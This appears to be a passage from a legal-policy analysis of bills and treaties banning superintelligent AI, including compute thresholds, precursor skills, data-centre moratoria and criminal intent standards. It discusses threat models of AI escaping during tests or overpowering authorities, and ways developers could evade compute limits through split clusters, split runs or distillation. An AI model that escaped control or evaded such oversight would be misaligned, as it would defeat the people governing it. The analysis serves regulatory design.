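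Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, for 13 November 2026. Mondaq described the bill as unlikely to get much further without the government's support. The US bill remains in committee, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, and faces a Republican majority that has struggled to agree on much milder rules.

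## Banning measurable steps towards such a system

Nobody can test whether a system meets an act's definition until the system exists, and by then the danger may exist too. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains why an order to destroy the system might come too late. A leading model may need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train, but it can then run on a few. The weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the largest openly released models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also leaves many copies on different machines. A court can order a company to delete them all, but nobody has found a reliable way to prove that it has.

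Drafters therefore ban precursors, which are the resources, skills and research aims that lead towards a banned system. Inspectors can count chips and testers can measure skills without having to predict what a future system would do to the army. Like any rule based on a proxy, such a ban will cover some harmless projects, and a clever developer may build something dangerous without breaking it.

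### What the British draft would measure

The draft from ControlAI has three kinds of precursor and treats each differently.

| Precursor | What the draft names | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Resource (clause 4) | The computing capacity of AI chips | Suppliers keep registers of their customers, but nobody faces a limit |
| Skill (clause 5) | Hacking, manipulation, obtaining money, developing high-risk technology | Developers must take precautions that ministers prescribe (clause 13) |
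| Accelerant (clause 6) | AI that does AI research | A criminal offence (clause 14) |

A listed resource must be measurable and an essential input to a process that contributes to superintelligence. Ministers would have to list compute and could add other resources. The draft defines compute as the capacity of chips "designed or configured primarily" to speed up AI work. A graphics card made for video games would therefore count only after someone had configured it primarily for AI.

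This definition measures how fast a person's chips can calculate, not how many calculations went into a particular model. It covers a company training a new system and one answering customers' questions with an old system alike. The draft also sets no maximum, so a company could own as many chips as it liked.

A skill counts as a precursor if getting better at it is a reasonable sign that a system is approaching superintelligence. The draft requires ministers to list the four skills in the table, and a system must have each of them "independently". This test disregards people who are only nominally involved, or who only supply resources, access or labour at the system's direction. A model that designs a nerve agent is acting independently if a chemist just follows its instructions, but not if the chemist runs the project and asks it for advice. The test concerns what a system can do, so a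 developer cannot escape it by pointing out that customers always supervise the model. Testers would have to remove the supervisor and see how far the model got.

Some of the skills are broader than their names suggest. The financial skill covers control of enough money to buy "infrastructure, services, personnel or other resources", and a few pounds is enough to buy a service. A share-trading program that runs unattended overnight may already qualify. The manipulation skill is better drafted. It requires the ability to get people to do seriously harmful things and excludes expression that the European Convention on Human Rights protects, so persuading someone to write an angry article doesn't count.

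Clause 13 requires ministers to prescribe precautions against material improvements in these skills, rather than banning the skills themselves. Developers would have to filter their training data, avoid rewarding these skills in training, and manage other abilities that might carry over. The last requirement is the hardest, because a model that gets better at ordinary programming usually gets better at hacking as well. A precaution strict enough to prevent this would also restrict programming, which is one of the most useful things AI does. To limit this harm, the draft requires the burden on a developer to be proportionate to the risk. Ministers must also give Parliament their evidence that the precautions are adequate and not excessive, and review it at least every six months.

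An improvement is "material" if an expert would consider it a meaningful increase. If a model completes 8 of 20 hacking tasks unaided and its successor completes 11, the difference could easily be luck. If the scores were 40 and 55 out of 100, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 30. The draft lets ministers specify test methods and thresholds, but the results would be evidence rather than conclusive proof.

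Clause 13 resembles ordinary regulation in that a developer who ignores the precautions without a reasonable excuse faces a fine. But clause 7 treats work designed to produce a material improvement in one of the four skills as work that facilitates superintelligence, which carries a sentence of up to life. For example, a security company might deliberately train a model to break into networks unaided so that it could warn their owners. The company could commit the main offence even if it took every precaution.

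### AI that does AI research

Supporters of a ban worry about automated research because it could make their other rules useless. As Barnett points out, a model that can do AI research could discover better algorithms just by running, without a large training run that inspectors could detect. Rules aimed at human researchers would also matter much less.

Clause 14 makes it an offence to engage intentionally in activities "falling within the description" of an accelerant. But clause 6 defines an accelerant as an objective, and it is not obvious how an activity can fall within an objective. A court would probably read the offence as covering work towards that objective, in which case a laboratory could be guilty even if its automated researcher never worked. It is less clear whether a company that only uses a finished research agent bought from somebody else is "enabling" anything, so "develops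 or uses" would be better wording.

The offence covers systems that carry out AI research to a substantial extent and with "material autonomy". A system has material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the objectives, agenda, designs or methods of the research, and no human being has specified or approved these "in advance of each material stage of direction or design".

According to Barnett, AI companies are racing to automate their research. One report he cites, Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* (2026), states that Claude, the company's model, wrote over 80% of the code merged there in May 2026. This figure does not establish the clause 14 offence, because it measures how much of the code Claude writes, not who decides what to write. If an engineer specifies each change before Claude writes the code, a person has settled the design and Claude lacks material autonomy.

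Suppose a laboratory has its agents look for better training methods. The laboratory is guilty if the agents pick the methods and start work without asking, but not if a researcher picks each method and the agents test it. Real projects will often fall somewhere in between. A researcher might approve a month's plan, and a few days later the agents might drop half of it because the early results were poor. The laboratory's guilt then depends on whether the change of plan began a new "material stage", a term the draft does not define.

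A single approval makes nearly everything legal if a whole project counts as one stage. But if every experiment counts as a stage, a laboratory whose agents start 1,000 experiments a day needs an approval every 29 seconds of an eight-hour day, which is too little time to read a research proposal.

The approver could also click "yes" to everything. Clause 5 disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement, but only when a court is deciding whether a system has one of the four skills. Clause 6 has no such rule, so a laboratory could arguably comply by paying someone to approve plans they don't understand. A drafter should require approval by a person who understood the proposal and had the power to refuse it, and should make the laboratory keep a record. That will work as long as people can understand the proposals, but once the agents are better researchers than their supervisors, even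 a conscientious approver may be guessing.

Clause 6 is also too broad in one respect. Engineers have for years used software that tests thousands of settings for a model overnight and keeps the best. The draft counts even a spam filter that learns as an AI system, so a firm that let such software redesign its spam filter could arguably commit a crime with a maximum sentence of life in prison. Limiting the clause to research on general-purpose AI would exclude most cases like this.

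### Counting operations

The best-developed proposal for a compute limit comes from Barnett's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. They would have preferred to limit models by their capabilities, but concede that nobody can confidently predict these before training. Compute is easier to define and measure, and a developer has to buy or rent it before training starts.

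The draft treaty has three limits:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the training first.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the treaty prohibits training, and for further training of models that existed before the treaty the prohibition starts at 10²³.

The treaty's technical body could make exceptions to the limits, for example for self-driving cars and medical technology. Scher and colleagues compare them to the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The cap gave both sides a number to check, so they did not have to agree on which warheads were too destructive.

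The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the threshold in MIRI's ban. Instead of banning the model, the Act requires its developer to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, though the developer can contest the presumption. California and New York set their disclosure rules at 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times MIRI's threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) found that proposed treaties generally have lower thresholds than existing laws. By Scher and colleagues' count, between 50 and 100 models had already passed MIRI's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP by the middle of 2025.

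Engineers can estimate a model's training compute from the number of parameters it has and the number of tokens it learns from. Parameters are the values that training adjusts, and tokens are pieces of text, usually a word or part of one.

> Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, a model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with 10¹¹ parameters (100 billion) on 10¹³ tokens (10 trillion) therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is six times the limit in MIRI's treaty, so the model would be illegal. It is below the European threshold for systemic risk, and it is 6% of the compute that brings a model under California's law.

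A statute that copies the formula could misclassify models that use only some of their parameters for each token, as many recent ones do. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the smaller parameter count, close to the 3 × 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues report, but 6 × 10²⁵ with the larger one, which would wrongly put the model above the European threshold. An act should count the operations the computers actually performed and leave the formula to expert witnesses.

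### How long a small cluster would take

A limit on training is hard to enforce if people can reach it with unmonitored chips. MIRI's treaty would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be kept in a monitored facility. The H100 is a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at its fastest common setting for training, which uses 8-bit numbers. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so Scher and colleagues assume they achieve half this speed. Sixteen chips would then perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and take 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, to perform 10²² operations. The table extends their calculation to the other limits.

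| Training compute (FLOP) | Where the figure comes from | Time on 16 H100s | H100s needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | MIRI, approval needed | 7.3 days | 2 |
| 10²³ | MIRI, ban on further training of old models | 73 days | 13 |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI, ban on all training | 2 years | 130 |
| 6 × 10²⁴ | The example model | 12 years | 780 |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | 20 years | 1,300 |
| 10²⁶ | California and New York | 200 years | 13,000 |

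These estimates ignore memory, which would slow the larger models down further. With 16-bit numbers the times would roughly double.

The two limits on new models fit the 16-chip rule well. A hobbyist is unlikely to pass 10²² by accident, and someone with an unmonitored cluster would need two years to reach 10²⁴, by which time better models would probably exist elsewhere. The limit on old models is much weaker, because an unmonitored cluster could reach it in ten weeks, starting from a model that may already be very capable.

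### How compute limits fail

A compute limit gets weaker every year because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues used an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 each year. Nine months later, Barnett gave estimates from 3 to 60. The table shows how soon a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would fit under the treaty's limits if each rate continued. The middle row is illustrative.

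| Yearly fall in compute needed | Down to 10²⁴ | Down to 10²² |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 10 times | 2 years | 4 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

At the end of the last column, someone could train today's most expensive kind of model in a week on a cluster that no inspector had to know about. Progress also comes in jumps. According to Scher and colleagues, one study credited the transformer alone, the design behind nearly all current language models, with a sevenfold saving. A ban on large training runs might slow this progress, since researchers use such runs to test their ideas, but nobody knows by how much.

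A developer can also improve a model after its main training. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to new tasks, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. For the example model, 1% is 6 × 10²² FLOP. A run of that size would fall below the threshold for MIRI's ban on further training, though it would need approval. Sixteen chips could complete it in 44 days.

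A limit on training computation is harder to apply to distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model gains much of the large one's ability with far less computation. Under the recitals of the EU AI Act, which explain its purpose, the total includes computation used to generate training data, but it would still leave out the computation used to train the large model. Including that too would make many small, harmless models illegal because their developers used text from larger ones.

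A model also uses compute while it works, which is known as inference. Many models give better answers if they have longer to reason or can make several attempts and keep the best. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing threshold regime attaches any duty to inference compute. Counting this compute would be complicated. A model with 10¹¹ parameters uses about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so a popular service producing a trillion tokens a day would use as much compute in a month as its training took. Because that total reflects how many customers the company has, a useful limit would have to apply to the compute spent on a single task, which is much harder to inspect. Barnett partly answers this problem by suggesting that dangerous amounts of inference may need large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching.

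Finally, a developer could divide the work among separate clusters. One hundred clusters of 16 chips would cost about $50 million and could, in theory, reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a week. If slow internet connections cut their speed to a tenth, they would still need only 73 days. The text of MIRI's treaty covers this by treating chips that work together as one cluster, wherever they are, but finding them would be difficult. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or leaving the search to intelligence agencies.

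Dividing the work over time is even easier. The treaty limits compute per training run, so a developer could argue that ten runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP on the same model are each legal. The EU act avoids this by counting cumulative compute.

### Keeping the limits up to date

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail". Most people who defend compute limits accept that the limits need regular changes. A proposed treaty described in *International Agreements on AI Safety* would have governments meet at least once a year to review the limit. Under MIRI's treaty, the head of the technical body could change a limit at once if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it.

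An annual review might be enough if efficiency improves threefold each year and the original limit leaves some margin. If efficiency improves sixtyfold each year, the limit has to halve about every two months. Lowering the limit at either rate would soon affect ordinary people. Even with threefold improvement, a limit of 10²⁴ would have to fall to about 4 × 10²¹ within five years, which 16 of today's chips can reach in three days.

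This is why MIRI's treaty also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on distributed training and better AI chips. It allows research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative, because a limit on compute alone lets AI improve through better algorithms. ControlAI's clause 6 stops AI systems from doing AI research on their own, but human researchers could still make training cheaper.

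A second safeguard is to combine compute limits with other tests. *Beyond Training* describes work by researchers who support compute thresholds but want them combined with capability tests and monitoring after release. In the EU, the Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below 10²⁵ FLOP. A compute limit is clear enough for a criminal offence, because a developer can calculate the total before starting. A test of hacking or weapons skills would catch distilled models and efficient new ones that fall below the limit. But the result arrives only after training, so such a test is a better basis for ordering a developer to stop than for imprisoning someone for having started.

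The British draft leaves the details of its precursors to regulations, which ministers can change without a new act. Unless the draft provides otherwise, the regulations become law if Parliament does not object. Adding a new skill would require a vote in both Houses. ControlAI probably meant to require a vote for new accelerants too, but clause 6 requires it for regulations "under subsection (5)", and the power to add accelerants is in subsection (4). Read literally, the clause would let a minister, without a vote, make another kind of research punishable by life imprisonment. English judges can correct an obvious slip, but they are more cautious in criminal law, so the drafter should correct the subsection number.

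Changing limits also create a problem of fairness. A training run can last for months, and a developer who started legally should not become a criminal halfway through because the number has changed. A compute offence for the test clause could read:

> No person shall train an AI model if the total operations performed in training it, and in training any earlier model whose weights it reuses, exceed the limit in force when that person's training began. Operations at all stages and on all computers count towards the total. The limit is 10²⁴ floating-point operations until both Houses of Parliament approve a different one.

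This covers split runs and fine-tuning but not distillation or inference, which an act would need the skill tests to cover. It would also ban even slight improvements to the many existing models already over the limit, so the legislature would probably want to add a small allowance for repairs.

### Stopping the buildings

Data centres are the bluntest precursor to regulate. An American proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes a broad AI law that expressly lifts the moratorium. Its great practical advantage over every other rule here is that a large building site is very hard to hide, so a violation could be proved without an expert explaining floating-point operations to a jury.

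The bill's summary, *Section by Section*, defines an AI data centre as either any facility used to develop or run AI models "at scale", or any facility with a peak load above 20 megawatts that has high-performance server racks or liquid cooling, whatever its purpose. The first test is vague, but a big AI site already meets it, so the second, more precise test mostly adds other facilities, such as a supercomputer centre for weather forecasting. The second test does save the government from having to prove what the owner plans to run.

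A court that used 20 megawatts as a guide to what "at scale" means would set the line far too high for a ban on dangerous training. An H100 chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, so a 20-megawatt site could hold about 14,000 of them. Those chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times MIRI's limit, in less than three months.

The moratorium also leaves existing data centres running, with no limit on what they train. Their owners could keep producing more capable models as algorithms improved. The moratorium might also let them install newer chips. Its summary forbids "upgrading of all new AI data center projects", but it is unclear whether an old building with new chips counts as a new project.

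The conditions for lifting the moratorium are mostly unrelated to extinction. The new law would have to provide for government approval of AI products before release, but also prevent job losses, share the industry's wealth, protect electricity customers and require union labour on building sites. A law that solved the safety problem would not meet these conditions if it did not protect electricity customers. However, one Congress cannot bind the next, so a later one could repeal the moratorium for any reason.

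Companies could respond by building abroad. The bill tries to prevent this by banning exports of advanced American AI chips to any country that lacks comparable protections for humanity, workers and the environment. Few if any countries would qualify for exports at first. Buyers abroad could still get chips designed and made in other countries, and American inspectors could not reach those chips.

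## Forbidden conduct, state of mind and exemptions

The test clause forbids people to "develop" dangerous AI. Many people contribute to a large model without developing it in the ordinary sense, including investors, chip sellers and the cloud companies that rent out data centres. A drafter has to decide which of them should risk prison, and the choice of verb largely determines who is covered.

### Choosing the verb

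| Verb | Whom it reaches | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Academics, students, anyone who publishes a useful idea | Most of them will never build anything |
| Train | Whoever runs the computation | Misses people who design a model or give a finished one new tools |
| Develop | Designers, programmers, testers and their managers | No clear beginning or end |
| Facilitate | Investors, chip sellers, cloud companies, data suppliers | No natural limit, since the electricity company also helps |
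| Possess | Anyone with a copy of the model | Includes inspectors and people who received a file unasked |
| Release | Companies that publish a model, employees who leak one | Does nothing about a system that escapes by itself |
| Operate | Customers as well as companies | May come too late |

"Develop" is a reasonable main verb for the ban, but alone it would not cover a thief who copied a finished system or a customer who ran one. According to Tom's Guide, the US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing a superintelligence. For other advanced systems, the Act would impose a temporary pause, during which nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, as The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reported. These verbs suit a pause because each describes something an engineer does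 at a computer, so a court can usually tell from the logs whether it happened.

According to Tom's Guide, the US bill would imprison "certain company decisionmakers and unaffiliated individuals". A junior engineer at a large company would seem to be safe from prison, but a hobbyist working alone would not. This makes some sense, because the engineer's employer decides what to build, while the hobbyist makes that decision personally. But sparing ordinary staff from prison also gives them less reason to refuse the work.

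An act needs a word like "facilitate" to cover investors and cloud companies, and ControlAI's draft of the UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill includes that word. The draft also lets a court consider funding decisions and the allocation of compute when deciding whether somebody influenced work in Britain. An American investor who sets a London laboratory's objectives from California could therefore commit the offence.

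ControlAI's draft has a sensible rule for suppliers of computing capacity. Any supplier that knows or suspects that a customer is using its capacity to break the act must report this to the government or face a civil penalty. A cloud company may have thousands of customers and little idea what most of them are doing. English courts have faced a similar problem with landlords. In *Sweet v Parsley* (1969), a teacher had let rooms in a farmhouse to tenants who smoked cannabis there without her knowledge. Magistrates convicted her of being concerned in managing premises used for that purpose, but the House of Lords quashed the conviction because Parliament could not have meant to punish someone who knew nothing about it.

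Open-source contributors, who write software that anyone may use, fit none of these verbs well. Suppose a volunteer adds a memory-saving method to a free programming library, and most AI companies adopt it. She has made any model that uses the method slightly easier to train, including a banned one she has never heard of. "Facilitate" read literally covers her, so her protection has to come from the state-of-mind requirement.

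When a high-risk system's code is publicly accessible, New York's bill A 3356 treats the platform that hosts it as the "operator". Officials can then deal with one company instead of several hundred volunteers. But the company does not control what the volunteers write, and deleting its copy of the code does not remove the others.

### New York forbids building but punishes running

Section 530 of A 3356, the bill's list of prohibited systems, shows how much can go wrong when an act has two verbs and punishes only one. It provides that no person shall "develop, in whole or in part, or operate" an AI system in the state that performs any of five things:

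- manipulating people subliminally, or exploiting a vulnerable group, in a way that leads or probably will lead to harm
- inflicting physical or emotional harm without a valid law-enforcement or self-defence purpose
- predicting what people will do and acting on the prediction in a way that infringes their liberty or other interests without legal justification
- obtaining or spreading private data illegally
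- acting as an autonomous weapon without meaningful human control.

The list does not include extinction, mass death or a general loss of human control. The second item would cover a system that killed everybody, because that is physical harm, but it might also cover a chatbot that broke bad news tactlessly.

The verb "performs" is also a problem, because a model that could wipe out humanity but has not yet hurt anyone performs none of the five acts. A judge might read "performs" as "is built to perform", since another subdivision states that the section prohibits development. That reading would cover a weapon but would not help much with a superintelligence built for scientific research.

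Elsewhere the bill tells the department of state to write rules that prevent the "creation and proliferation" of systems able to cause substantial harm to society without justification. Officials could use this power against extinction risk, but breaking one of their rules would not be the felony in section 530.

That felony is narrower than the prohibition. According to the section's introductory findings, the state has a compelling interest in preventing the creation of such systems, and the section forbids developing them. But only those who knowingly operate one, "publicly or privately", commit a felony under the section.

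Suppose a company in Albany spends two years building a weapon that chooses its own targets. It has broken the prohibition from an early stage, and it may face an order to stop and the bill's general penalties. But nobody there has committed the felony until someone switches the weapon on. A test run in the company's own laboratory would probably be enough, since private operation counts. This delay is tolerable for a weapon, because most weapons stay under control during a test. Supporters of an extinction ban worry that a superintelligence might escape during one, so for them the felony would apply only at about the point when it is too late to prevent the harm.

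The felony also applies only to a "member, officer, director or employee" of an operator, so a programmer working alone has a fair argument that it does not apply to him. The staff of a website that hosts public code are more exposed than the people who wrote the code, because the bill treats the website as the operator. Section 430 of A 8195, a 2023 New York State Assembly bill, contained the same prohibition and felony, and the sponsors carried the mismatch over into the 2025 bill.

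### The demand to stop

Under section 530, if the secretary of state discovers that someone is developing or operating a prohibited system, the secretary may issue a written demand that the person stop within a period the secretary chooses. The demand becomes "finally and irrevocably binding" unless the recipient asks for a hearing within the time allowed. The recipient must stop work before asking, and may not restart unless the decision is favourable. Either side can appeal the decision.

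Stopping work before the hearing is right for a system that might be irreversible once finished. Wrongly stopping a project would set the company back some months, but wrongly letting it continue could do far more harm. However, the bill sets no minimum period for requesting a hearing, so a secretary could in principle allow only a single afternoon. Allowing ten working days would add little danger if the work had already stopped.

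The demand also makes the felony easier to prove. The bill protects anyone who had no "explicit or implicit knowledge" of the prohibited system, but after a demand it presumes that all members, officers and directors knew. They can rebut this, for example by showing that the demand letter never arrived. Ordinary employees can also commit the felony, but the presumption does not cover them, so a prosecutor would have to prove what an engineer knew.

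What a person must know to be guilty is less clear. A director who has read the letter knows that the system exists and that an official considers it illegal, but she may still believe that the official is wrong. If "knowledge of the prohibited system" means knowing that the system exists, she is guilty if she keeps operating it. If it means knowing the features that make the system illegal, the letter is only evidence that she knew them. A drafter should choose between these meanings, and the second is fairer.

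### Intention and recklessness in the British draft

Clause 7 of ControlAI's draft covers people who develop or facilitate a superintelligence intentionally or with "reckless disregard" for the risk. Someone charged with the intentional offence can't argue in defence that they meant to produce benefits of any kind, were following a voluntary safety code, or did the work as an adjunct to other research. Without these exclusions, almost every AI company would have a defence, since nearly all promise benefits and many publish safety codes.

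Clause 8 defines reckless disregard more widely than English lawyers would expect, because a developer who never thought about the danger can be guilty. There must have been a substantial risk that the activities could develop or facilitate a superintelligence. The accused must also have gone ahead despite the risk, or failed to give it due consideration, where a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have done so.

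English courts abandoned a similar rule in *R v G* (2003). Two boys, aged 11 and 12, had set fire to some newspapers behind a shop. They expected the fire to burn itself out, but it caused about £1 million of damage. The House of Lords quashed their convictions because recklessness in that offence required them to have been aware of the risk. Clause 8 returns to something like the older rule, but it compares the defendant with a person of the same expertise, which would have protected the boys. Such a rule is much easier to justify for a company with a billion-pound research budget than for children.

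The presumptions in clause 8 are harder to defend. The draft presumes that a substantial risk existed if the accused's work is materially connected with a material improvement in a precursor skill, such as hacking. If the accused also breached a government-prescribed precaution at the time, and the breach was connected with that risk, the breach establishes recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary.

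Suppose a company's new model solves 55 of 100 hacking problems, up from 40 for its previous model, and the company forgot to filter some hacking manuals out of the training data. The prosecution could easily prove both facts, and together they would establish an offence with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The model may have been very ordinary, and the prosecution would have offered no evidence that it was close to being able to overpower the police.

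The company could reply with evidence that it had acted responsibly, but it is less certain whether the company could dispute the risk. The presumption about recklessness expressly gives way to contrary evidence, but the presumption about risk has no such wording, and a prosecutor could argue that Parliament left it out on purpose. A court would probably reject that argument in so serious a case, but the drafter should still add the wording.

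When deciding whether the accused was reckless, the court must consider any warnings and test results they ignored and any extra precautions they took. But it must disregard precautions meant to manage the risks of a finished superintelligence rather than prevent one from being built. A laboratory would therefore get no credit for even an excellent containment system, which is consistent with the view that no such system would work.

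The clause 9 offence of deploying or operating a superintelligence requires intention. Courts would probably require the accused to know what kind of system it was, so a company that carelessly ran a superintelligence bought from someone else would commit no offence under that clause. This is odd, because the draft punishes carelessly building a superintelligence, and running one is more dangerous.

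### Making employees prove their innocence

Clause 22 extends every offence in the draft to individuals who are "wholly or partly responsible" for another person's crime, or who take part in activities that contribute to it. Individuals have a defence if they can show all three of the following: that they did not intend to take part in activities that would or might amount to an offence, that they could not reasonably have known they were doing so, and that they took all reasonable steps to avoid it.

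This protects the volunteer programmer quite well, and a cleaner or an accountant would normally have little trouble. It is hard on people who work on safety inside AI companies. A researcher may think her employer's next model could be a superintelligence and stay because she hopes to make it less dangerous. She knows that the work "might" amount to an offence, so she cannot show that she could not reasonably have known. A colleague who has never thought about it has a better chance of showing that.

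The draft softens this by requiring ministers to set up a whistle-blowing scheme, with immunity for people who report in good faith and have taken reasonable steps to prevent a breach. It also requires a self-reporting scheme for accidents. The researcher could therefore protect herself by reporting her employer. It is debatable whether she should have to do so before anyone has broken the law, and some safety staff would resign instead.

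Putting the burden of proof on the accused also changes how prosecutors would use the draft. They must prove intent to convict a company of the intentional offence, but to convict one of its engineers through clause 22, they need only prove that the company committed an offence and that the engineer took part. The engineer then has to prove the defence. A fairer version would require the engineer only to present some evidence for the defence, which the prosecution would then have to disprove.

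### What the test clause would need

The table shows which of four developers would be guilty under different versions of the test clause, assuming the system actually creates a substantial risk of extinction.

| Developer | Intention to cause extinction | Knowledge of the risk | Recklessness (aware of the risk) | UK clause 8 standard | No mental element |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of a doomsday cult who wants everyone dead | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
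| Engineer who puts the risk at 10% and continues | Not guilty | Probably guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Executive who thinks the risk is nonsense and orders no tests | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Careful team that ran every test and was wrong | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Probably not guilty | Guilty |

A clause that required an intention to cause extinction would apply to almost nobody except cults. Under *R v Woollin* (1998), English juries may find intention where a result was virtually certain and the accused knew it, but that would not cover an engineer who thinks the disaster will probably not happen.

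The British draft gets round this by requiring the prosecution to prove that the accused was trying to build a system of the banned kind, but not that he wanted anyone to die. Some companies openly say they are trying to build superintelligence, but that may not be enough to prove intention. They use the word for an extremely capable system, while clause 3 bans one that could overcome the authorities, and a company could argue that it never meant to build one of those. The draft rules out good purposes as a defence, but that doesn't answer this argument, which is about what the company was trying to build, not why.

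Nobody can know in advance that a system will cause extinction, so a knowledge requirement makes sense only if it means knowledge of the risk. Even then, an executive could avoid liability by ordering no tests, unless the prosecution could show that he suspected the truth and deliberately avoided finding out. American and English courts often treat such deliberate avoidance as equivalent to knowledge.

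A knowledge or recklessness standard also discourages candour. Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning Anthropic's models with what people want, wrote in a post quoted by Mondaq that AI "could kill all humans", and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Prosecutors could use a remark like that as evidence, though it would be weak evidence because it concerns AI in general and not a particular model. Company lawyers would still tell staff to stop making such remarks, and the public would lose some of its best warnings.

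Company promises could be used in the same way. According to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, OpenAI and Meta promised to stop development if their systems became too dangerous to operate safely. A company that made such a promise and then continued past its own limit could hardly claim that it had never considered the risk, though a company that had made no promise could claim this more easily.

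The US bill requires recklessness, at least for the offences that carry prison. In American law, recklessness usually means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. An engineer who recognises the risk and proceeds anyway is therefore guilty, but an executive has a defence if he sincerely but overconfidently believes the system is safe. Such overconfidence is common among people who start technology companies.

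With no mental element, even the careful team is guilty. Supporters could reasonably say they want this, because the only sure way to avoid the offence would be to build nothing that might qualify. But leaving the mental element out of the text, as the test clause does, would probably not create strict liability. Courts presume that serious crimes require a guilty mind unless the legislature clearly provides otherwise. *Staples v. United States* (1994) concerned a statute on unregistered machine guns that specified no mental element and carried up to ten years in prison. The US Supreme Court held that the government had to prove the owner knew his rifle could fire automatically. So a legislature that wants strict liability has to state it explicitly in the law and defend that choice.

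Creating an offence that doesn't require intent or knowledge is politically difficult. In 2026 the House of Lords voted by 203 to 148 to make it an offence to supply a chatbot that promotes terrorism or gives advice on it. De Wolfe reports in *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots that promote terrorism* that the Home Office minister Lord Hanson objected to the proposal because it would criminalise people "without requiring intent or knowledge" and leave them to rely on risk assessment as a defence. The Lords were not persuaded, but Hanson was speaking for the government, and a ban would need its support.

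The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February and separate from the state's audit law, would instead protect developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. If a state passed both this bill and a strict extinction ban, a careful company's engineers could be imprisoned for creating the risk of a disaster, even if the company would not have to compensate the victims if one occurred.

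The law should probably create two offences. One should carry a long prison sentence and require that the offender was aware of the risk. The other should impose a large fine on a developer that was unaware because it skipped the required tests, so that developers can't escape punishment by staying ignorant.

### Banning a purpose or banning an act

Older bans on dangerous technology have taken two different approaches to forbidden conduct, state of mind and exemptions. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bases its ban on purpose. Its members undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The treaty does not list forbidden germs, so it also covers ones nobody has invented yet.

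The American statute that implements the treaty, 18 U.S.C. 175, makes it a crime to knowingly develop, produce, transfer or possess a biological agent "for use as a weapon". In 2001 Congress added a lesser offence for possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that research, protection or another peaceful purpose does not reasonably justify. Under the lesser offence, a prosecutor does not have to prove a plan to kill people and can instead point to the size of the stock, such as a tonne of anthrax at a vaccine laboratory that may need only a few grams.

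Purpose tests can still leave people with harmless aims under investigation. In 2004 the FBI investigated Steve Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, as a possible bioterrorist after police found laboratory equipment and bacteria in his house. He used them in exhibitions about biotechnology. A grand jury charged him only with mail and wire fraud over how he had obtained the bacteria, and a judge dismissed the case in 2008.

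A purpose test would work much worse for AI, because developers of the most advanced models have peaceful and mostly sincere purposes. The same model may design cancer drugs and also escape, and you can't tell from the amount of computing power which of these its owners intended. So the biological weapons formula, the obvious precedent for an extinction ban, would acquit nearly everyone the ban's supporters worry about.

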